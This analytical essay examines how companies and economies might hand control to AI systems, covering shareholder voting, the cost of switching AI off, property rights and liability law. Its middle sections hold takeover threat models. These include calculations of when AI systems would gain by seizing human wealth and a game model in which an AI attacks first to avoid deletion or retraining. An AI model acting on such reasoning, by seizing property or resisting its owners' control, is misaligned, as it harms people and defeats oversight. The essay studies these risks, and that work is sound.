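A larger change to shareholder voting, which does not depend on AI, came on 2 December 2026, when the SEC told investment managers that they and their clients may agree on much less voting. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, a manager with authority to vote must still serve the client's best interest. But The National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* explains that managers of passive funds may, with the client's informed consent, abstain on everything, vote only on specified matters or not vote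 at all. They may also copy other shareholders' votes, which the SEC calls mirror voting, or pass the choice to the fund's investors. The guidance affects three giant firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, according to Mint's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026). K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) reports that the SEC's definition of "passive" includes funds that trade by quantitative rules, so a fund that lets a computer model pick its shares could give up voting them.

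Suppose the pump company is listed on a stock exchange. Allies of its management own 30 per cent of the shares, index funds own 25 per cent, and other outside investors own 45 per cent. Removing a Delaware director takes a majority of all shares entitled to vote, not just those voted. If the index funds do not vote, the other outside investors cannot remove anybody, even if they all agree. They would normally have to wait for the next annual election, in which the candidates with the most votes usually win. If the funds instead use mirror voting, splitting their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, three-fifths of their shares go against the directors, who lose by 60 per cent to 40.

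Small investors are also losing other ways to object. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, Christina Sautter and Aditya Baheti wrote that a shareholder's right to submit a proposal, examine a company's records or sue on its behalf now depends on how much stock she owns. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026) argues that corporate insiders want this result and use procedural hurdles to silence ordinary shareholders. Proposals on environmental matters fell from 180 in 2023 to 133 in 2025, and average support for them fell from 24 to 15 per cent, according to figures in The Daily Upside. This decline is weak evidence of lost power, because investors may have liked the proposals less. The lost rights matter more, because an investor who suspected that the pump company's system was hoarding profits would need to see the company's records.

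### The price of switching the system off

Suppose the investors win anyway and elect a new board. The pump company sells $400 million of pumps a year and makes a $40 million profit. The directors can switch off the system at any time, but the company would then need two years to hire buyers and relearn the trade, and rivals would take 20 per cent of its sales during that time. If each lost dollar of sales reduces profit by 30 cents, switching off the system costs $24 million a year, or $48 million in all.

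The directors fear that the system's expansion plan will lose the shareholders $100 million. Switching the system off would prevent that loss but cost $48 million, so they should do it only if they think the plan is at least 48 per cent likely to fail. Most of their evidence about that risk comes from the system itself. A truthful adviser like the one Greenblatt imagines could give them a better estimate, but would not change the cost of switching the system off. The old directors faced the same cost, so the shareholders may find that the new board follows the same policy.

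The company could have prepared for this by keeping a small purchasing team, at $2 million a year, that placed some of the orders itself. If rivals then took only 5 per cent of sales, switching off would cost $12 million over the two years, and the directors could act on a 12 per cent risk. The team would take a twentieth of the annual profit, which supports Greenblatt's view that control can be cheap. But the company would have to pay for the team every year, as Krueger's argument implies, and a board trying to match its rivals' costs would be tempted to cut it.

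Without such a team, switching off the system costs more as rivals improve. Once rivals could take half the company's sales, switching it off would cost $120 million, so the directors would leave it running even if they were certain that the plan would lose $100 million.

Most of this cost comes from acting alone. If every pump maker switched off its system at once, none would lose sales to another. But each would gain by secretly keeping its own system on, and an agreement among competitors to hold back might break competition law. Douglas similarly described a chief executive who notices that her company is doing something harmful to stay competitive. She can shut down a department, but she cannot stop the other companies. Greenblatt accepted that owners who each sought power for themselves could in principle all end up losing it, though he saw no very plausible case. The pump makers are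 at most a partial example, because their shareholders can no longer afford to stop the systems but still own the profits.

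## Whether property stays secure when its owners no longer produce anything

The pump company's shareholders cannot run the business or afford to switch off the system that does, but they still own the profits. If most of the economy reached this point, people would live on rents and dividends while AI systems did all the work. It is not obvious why the systems, or the institutions they run, would keep paying them.

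The law would still protect the property of owners who no longer produce anything, but someone has to enforce it. Kulveit criticizes economists for usually assuming in their models that property is secure. In practice, he argues, a property right is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company. It is worth something only as long as the state can detect a violation, is willing to stop it and has the force to do so. If AI systems come to staff the registries, the courts and perhaps the security forces, human owners will depend on those systems to detect violations, decide whether to stop them and carry out the decision.

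### Why owners protect each other's claims

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026), argues that owners who no longer produce anything could still keep their property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the rest of America does not seize Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Sympathy for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the main reason is that other property owners would wonder who was next. People would also work and invest less, so there would be less to buy, even for those who had lost nothing.

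His historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, he quoted falls of 80 per cent in industrial output, 40 per cent in the grain harvest and almost 60 per cent in the population of Moscow and Petrograd. Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing much of its wealth in a world war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so the example is weaker evidence of what would happen if someone took from people who produced nothing.

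Assadi treats secure property as the solution to a coordination game, in which each player does best by following the rule that the others follow. In his account, this does not require owners to like each other, be equally strong, trade or have human values. He points out that hunter-gatherers force a successful hunter to share his kill and have sometimes murdered hunters who refused, so respect for large private fortunes is hardly a human instinct. He also refers readers to the economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009).

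Assadi recommends giving AI systems with stable goals the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. No AI system has these rights today. A system with savings would then have something to lose if confidence in property collapsed. People would no longer own these systems, though they could still own land, data centres and companies. Assadi compared this to the abolition of slavery, after which former slave owners kept their other property. His plan therefore gives up the sceptic's first premise, that humans own the AI. He also told Filan that AI systems will probably control most property whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. At best, then, his plan would protect people from absolute disempowerment while their share of the world's wealth shrank.

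### When a seizure would pay

A simple test shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose that humans hold a share h of all wealth and AI systems hold the rest, 1 − h. By seizing everything that humans own, the systems gain h. If the seizure also costs them a fraction q of their own wealth, through fighting, sabotage or lost confidence, they lose q(1 − h). Seizure pays only if

q < h / (1 − h)

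| Human share of wealth (h) | Loss that cancels the takers' gain (q) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

The less people own, the less anyone gains by taking it. Alaska's trillion dollars is well under 1 per cent of American wealth, so seizing it would be a mistake if it even slightly reduced confidence in property elsewhere. People would be in most danger if they still owned half of all wealth but could no longer defend it.

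Whether AI systems would gain from seizing human property depends almost entirely on how other owners would interpret the seizure. Suppose a panic about property would cost the systems 40 per cent of their wealth, a figure borrowed from the fall in the Russian grain harvest. If humans held 5 per cent of all wealth, a 13 per cent chance of such a panic would be enough to make seizure not worth the risk. But if the systems were sure that nobody would treat the seizure as a precedent, they would need to consider only the cost of the fighting, which might be very small.

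The test treats all AI systems as one taker, which makes seizure look less tempting than it might be. A smaller group that took everything humans owned would gain as much but suffer only its own share of the damage. If it held a tenth of all wealth, it could take the humans' 5 per cent and come out ahead as long as it lost less than half of its own wealth. Most of the damage would fall on others, so deterring the group would depend on their willingness to stop or punish it.

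Filan similarly worried that each AI system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize something is 63 per cent. Assadi called the possibility somewhat concerning and said that AI systems might police each other to protect the property system as a whole.

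### Whether other owners would feel threatened

Filan's main objection is that AI systems could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do not. Even the weakest AI system with a job would then be safe, and nobody with a job would have reason to defend humans. Assadi replied that a system with a job today may later become obsolete. Like the humans, it would then have savings but no useful work, so it would not want a rule that lets workers take property from those who don't work.

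This reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that older systems cannot keep up. Filan thinks designers could make AI systems much easier to upgrade than people, in which case a system might expect to stay useful indefinitely. Assadi's second answer is that weaker AI systems could go on strike. Suppose the best systems do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might stop working or demand higher pay. Filan points out that the best systems could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could destroy them first and leave nothing to steal. Filan considers it an open question whether computers would still be easier to wreck once they were valuable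 enough to guard.

All of this concerns AI systems that save for themselves. The pump company's system has no savings to lose. If systems like it ran the economy, the fear of being the next to lose property would have to come from the companies and states they serve, which do have assets.

Assadi considers three arrangements that might replace property rights for everyone. In one, a single AI system far ahead of all others owns everything, so there are no other owners to alarm. This would probably require AI to improve its own software at an explosive rate. He gives such rapid improvement only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, because the supply of chips would not grow in the meantime and the systems would have to generate all their own data.

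In another scenario, AI systems with a superhuman ability to coordinate respect only each other's property. If they could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights at all, but Assadi doubts that they could. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal because neither can reveal its strength without giving away an advantage, or because neither can commit itself to keeping the deal later. They could show each other their code, but a neural network is hard to interpret even for the system that runs on it. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

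Kulveit doubts that standard economics applies to AI systems, because market models assume that one can count the players, while an AI system can copy itself, merge with another or run as many instances at once. A million copies with the same goals might not need a treaty, because they would have nothing to bargain over. Assadi's argument therefore depends less on how many AI systems there are than on how many separate interests they have.

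In the last of the three, AI systems respect only each other's property. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that mixed coalitions of people and AI systems are at least as likely as a war between the two. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would make the division between people and AI systems more important, and he cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

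He also argues that a large gap in sophistication need not make property insecure. A man who sells ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's legal structure, but Amazon does not take his stock. This comparison omits the state, which is stronger than both and would punish Amazon for theft. That protection would be weaker if Amazon also ran the courts.

As a counterexample, Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that more powerful beings might one day follow their example. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how future AI might judge them. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and his impression is that most of them still eat meat.

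When Filan asked for a number, Assadi guessed that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery would be around 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed much of the risk that remains with property rights to the possibility of one system, or one tightly coordinated group, racing ahead of everyone else.

### What conquerors took

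Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much stronger societies have taken from weaker ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico. He also retold a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

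These examples mostly concern people who were still useful. By Assadi's own account, the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols spared the farmers in order to tax them. Neither reason would protect people whom nobody needed as workers or intermediaries. India's royal houses are closer to owners who produce nothing, because they lived largely on inherited wealth. But the independent Indian state took their lands without abolishing private property for everyone else.

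The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming, which would let them live on less land and give up the rest to settlers. The Cherokee adopted it, along with a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and instead of stopping them, Andrew Jackson's administration sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned that they could not trust American promises, which made later wars more costly.

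The seizure of Cherokee land set a precedent mainly for other tribes. White Americans saw Native Americans as a separate class, so they did not conclude that the government would take their own farms next, and they went on buying land and investing in it. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had the better legal claim. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory.

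Even under Jefferson's policy, the tribes would have lost most of their land. Assadi told Filan that tribes that farmed in the modern way might have needed only 10 per cent of it, and that they would have given up the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". He considers this policy economically rational, though he does not call it just. If AI systems treated people in the same economically rational way, people would survive but keep only a small fraction of what they had owned.

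Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. European settlers found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a brief war, and the colony later confined the survivors to a penal settlement. Assadi sees two differences from the future he expects: the gap in technology was enormous from the start, and the two sides had never shared a system of property. The second difference seems real, since AI systems are developing inside human companies and under human law. The technology gap may eventually become as large as it was in Tasmania, but he expects people and AI systems to have shared a system of property for a long time by then. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Cherokee had shared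 treaties and courts with the Americans for decades and still lost their land.

### Whether owning AI makes conflict more likely

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a recommendation much like Assadi's through a different argument. They consider AI systems that can plan long-term and have goals that partly conflict with people's. This is misalignment, a different danger from structural control transfer. But their argument bears on the sceptic's first premise, because they think human ownership would itself push people and AI systems towards conflict.

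Under current law, a company can delete or retrain any AI system it owns, and courts and police would help it do so. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth less to its owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system should therefore expect its owner to replace it, which gives it a reason to attack first and gives people who understand this a reason to attack before it does.

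Salib and Goldstein represent the choice as a game. Each side can either attack, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The payoffs are invented, but only their order matters to this result.

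A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. In the model, it can lead humans to keep exploiting the AI but treat it a little better, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. Both prefer this to war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be stable, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would then do better by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right, because they would gain by violating it.

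Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. But humans and AI systems could make many small trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

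This calculation treats a distant trade as worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein note that if future trades counted for less, the two sides would generally need more of them. But if each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth exactly 5,000, and at any steeper discount no number of trades can beat a successful attack. The same holds if each trade has a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last. Even when peace is worth more, attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so each side has to trust the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AI could help create that trust.

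They concede that the remedy fails if people have nothing to offer, but hope that comparative advantage will prevent this. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them faster herself. An AI system that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for what it needs most, which gives it a reason to let them starve.

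Kulveit also objects to arguments from comparative advantage because AI systems can copy themselves. The lawyer hires an accountant because she cannot be in two places at once. An AI system would pay a person at most roughly what it costs to run another copy of itself, which could be far less than the person needs to live on. Once people produce nothing of value, trade no longer gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace. The case for secure property would then depend on Assadi's argument alone, which he designed for that situation.

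### Losing property without a seizure

Assadi's argument and the game model both mainly concern force. The destruction a war would cause may deter an attack without protecting what people own. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources. If humans held 5 per cent and AI systems were certain to win, fighting would take the systems from 95 per cent of the original total to 80 per cent, so they would rather not fight. But humans would end up with nothing, so they would rather give up four-fifths of their property than fight, and the systems could gain by threatening a war they did not want.

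AI systems might not even need a threat to take people's property. In an online debate about property after AI, one participant imagined eight billion people with no useful work and eight trillion AI systems that did everything. If the systems could vote, they could tax land and other property so heavily that people could not afford to stay alive. This participant argued that retired people are safe today because the young expect to retire, care about their parents and would find it hard to organise against them. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of organising might also apply to AI systems, and they might soon overcome it. Another participant answered, much as Assadi does, that somebody could later do the same to the systems. The first replied that whether this would deter the systems might depend on how averse to risk they were and how much they gained from investment, trade and specialisation.

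Taxes are a more serious problem for the coordination argument than seizures, because owners are used to being taxed. Britain's heavier inheritance taxes helped to break up the landed estates, but fear of losing their mills did not stop factory owners from investing. Suppose that people paid an extra annual tax of 3 per cent of their wealth that AI systems did not pay. If people started with only a small part of all wealth, and everyone otherwise earned the same return, the human share would halve in about 23 years. The tax would bring its beneficiaries little in any one year, so even slight alarm among owners would make it a mistake, but a familiar tax might cause no alarm.

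Inflation can have a similar effect on people who keep their savings in cash or fixed-rate bonds. At 10 per cent a year, their money loses half its buying power in a little over seven years, even though the number of dollars in their accounts doesn't fall. Land and company shares give better protection, which again favours people who are already rich.

A government could also change the rules on who may own what. Salib and Goldstein observe that non-citizens and foreign companies often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. They use this to argue that AI systems might be secure without political rights. The same reasoning doesn't apply to people who own property but produce nothing, since a government would lose none of those benefits by taxing them.

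People might also give their property away. Kulveit compares humans among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults, who can often change what the child wants just by explaining or demonstrating something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and he suggests that adults might one day need similar protection. Without it, an owner could sell her shares cheaply or leave them to a trust managed by an AI system, and believe she had chosen well. The transfer would be valid, so no court would have grounds to intervene.

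## Whether legal liability keeps a human answerable

Courts have clearer grounds to intervene when somebody gets hurt. Suppose the pump company's AI system switches to a cheaper foundry, and a cracked casting injures a worker at a customer's plant. The worker cannot sue the system, because it is not a legal person and has no money, but she can sue the company that sold the pump and perhaps the developer that supplied the AI. The sceptic's second premise is that some person or company always has to answer for the harm in this way. A company that expects to pay for its system's mistakes has a reason to test the system, monitor it and remain able to stop it.

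The worker could sue for negligence or under product liability. For negligence, she has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. For product liability, she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, only that the pump was defective and that the defect hurt her. The company might answer that the AI system chose the foundry, not anyone at the company. A court would then have to decide whether the system's acts count as the company's own, a question lawyers call attribution.

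### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling on attribution concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt booked flights after asking the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but refused the refund, and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

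In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Rivers (2024) called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. It then applied ordinary negligence law. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of its site against another. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, fifteen months after the flights.

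Lawyers disagree a little about how much the case matters. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier rulings about pre-programmed tools, while Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) holds that it created no new law. In a message to other law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), Hedley warned that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada never explained its argument or described how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had an easy job. Still, the airline's defence has not gained ground since. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously.

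### Suing the makers

American claimants have also sued the companies that build the AI. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, got none of them, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday, reasoning that employers had made it their agent by handing it part of their hiring. In May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. She had not decided whether the tools discriminated, but by her reasoning a developer can become liable when its customers delegate decisions to it.

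Megan Garcia's case tested product liability. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports that she sued the chatbot company Character.AI, Google and Google's parent in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so no higher court reviewed that ruling.

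By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, and listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. It hopes to resolve all the legal claims against it in the bankruptcy, including Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A sceptic could count this as liability working, since the company restricted its service for minors and may now close. But it also shows that liability stops adding deterrence once the harm exceeds a company's assets, because a company with $50 million can lose only that much even if it does $5 billion of harm.

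OpenAI has far more to lose, and it faces a growing number of suits. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes claims by the parents of a 16-year-old, by a Florida pastor and, in October 2026, by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had allegedly cut her medication on ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI denies responsibility in the 16-year-old's case and attributes the epilepsy case to an older model. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

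### The law in December 2026

Europe is making such claims easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts will be able to order a defendant to disclose evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, a claimant who still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a claim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The law firm Reed Smith points out that companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment when they judge whether it is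 defective.

The Directive also makes a manufacturer liable for bad updates, and for missing safety updates, while the product remains under its control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that means for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This rule should encourage developers to maintain systems they have already sold. It might also give a few of them a reason to surrender the ability to change those systems, though they would remain liable for defects present at the time of sale.

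Only human beings can claim under the Directive, so the pump company could not use it against its AI supplier. The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear any losses their AI agents cause. People can still bring contract and fault claims under national law, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

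The new rules will also take effect unevenly. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each member state must pass its own law to implement the Directive. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, and Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

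In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability rules again in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Among other things, the Socialists and Greens want rules for dividing responsibility among the several companies behind a single AI system, which Jahangir (2026) discussed with the Socialist member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

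Italy's Decree 160, in force since 30 September 2026, presumes causation in some AI cases unless the defendant disproves it, and lets victims sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety.

In the United States, the main proposals have not become law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties later pushed to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Florida's attorney general wants companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes to face fines,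 pay victims and have outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### Companies with nobody in them

These rules all work only if there is a person or company to sue. To keep an AI system from becoming the defendant instead, three American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill of 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

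The European Parliament took a different approach in 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape liability. Salib and Goldstein argue that laws designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight, but that legal duties would not deter the systems themselves unless they had something to lose. Their argument is reasonable for a system with its own goals, but less convincing for the pump company's system, which has none. If that system were the only defendant, the company would have a good defence in Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

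Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that AI systems can gain most of what legal personhood provides without a new law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can organise it almost as they like through an operating agreement. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member and writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. She then gives the company some money and resigns. The company has no human members, but it can still own property, make contracts and sue. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule. In another version, two LLCs own each other, so each company's only member is the other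 company.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that such companies would be especially useful to criminals, and that states would be slow to ban them because they compete for registration fees. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that LLC law does not allow his scheme. A judge might well agree with Scherer, since it is odd for an agreement among members to bind a company with no members. But state laws against AI personhood would not obviously rule the scheme out, because the legal person in it is the LLC.

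A company like this could still be sued, and a court could take everything it owned, but no human would mind the loss. This weakens the sceptic's argument, though perhaps less than it seems to, because limited liability already protects the pump company's shareholders from losing more than they invested. The pump company also doesn't need Bayern's loophole, because it has people in every position where the law requires them.

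### When nobody has a claim

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI allege far worse failures. Structural control transfer can happen without any failure, and then no one has a clear claim against the pump company for handing its decisions to a machine. The twelve buyers lost their jobs, but a company may lawfully close a department it no longer needs. The old foundry lost an order it had no right to keep. Customers got sound pumps for less money, and the shareholders got richer. The public may have lost something if thousands of companies do the same, but courts don't award damages for a decline in human influence, and no member of the public has an injury to show a judge.

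Liability can also push companies to delegate more. American courts sometimes judge negligence by a test that Judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. A human check that prevents no accidents fails this test however little it costs.

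A human check costs a company more if it causes accidents. Suppose injuries cost the pump company $6 million a year when its buyers chose the castings, and $2 million now that the AI system chooses them. The small purchasing team that would keep the company able to switch off the system costs $2 million a year in wages. If its members sometimes overrule the system and get worse results, as the managers in the hiring study did, injury costs might rise to $3 million. The team would then cost the company $3 million a year, including $1 million in added liability. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. They wrote that once machines diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law may require hospitals to use the machines, and doctors may gradually lose the skill to check them.

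### The person who takes the blame

A company could respond to liability by keeping a human in the process mainly to be held responsible. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a badly designed automated system, the human takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, even if she had little control over what happened.

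In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching. But Uber had designed her job, which required her to keep watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, and people do that badly.

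Juries sometimes blame the company as well as the human using its product. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using its Autopilot software. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. So a company that relies on a human to take the blame risks being held liable itself, at least where the victim can afford a long lawsuit.

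Insurance may still encourage the practice. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical case in which AI software adds a false detail to a patient's notes and the patient dies. If a doctor read the notes and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and her insurance should pay. If the notes triggered a prescription with no doctor involved, it is much less clear that the policy applies. A hospital therefore has a reason to make a doctor click "approve", whether or not she has time to read the notes. The pump company's finance director, who presents the system's plan as her own so that the board can rely on it, is in much the same position as that doctor.

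### What insurers ask for

The sceptic can reply that nominal supervision will not satisfy people who have money at stake. Jorge Monroy, who advises companies on how juries think, expects jurors to see through it. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, he warns that they may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Insurers could go further and refuse to cover a company until it showed that somebody could actually stop its systems.

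So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other claims from a company's general liability policy. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anybody's use of AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to the policies that protect directors personally.

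Insurers have withdrawn less cover than these filings suggest. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that AIG adopts the standard forms automatically and may never use the exclusions, and that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. But new cover is small. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more. An uninsured company has more reason to be careful, because it would pay for any harm itself, but an insurer that excludes that harm gives the company no instructions about how to keep control and sends no inspector to check.

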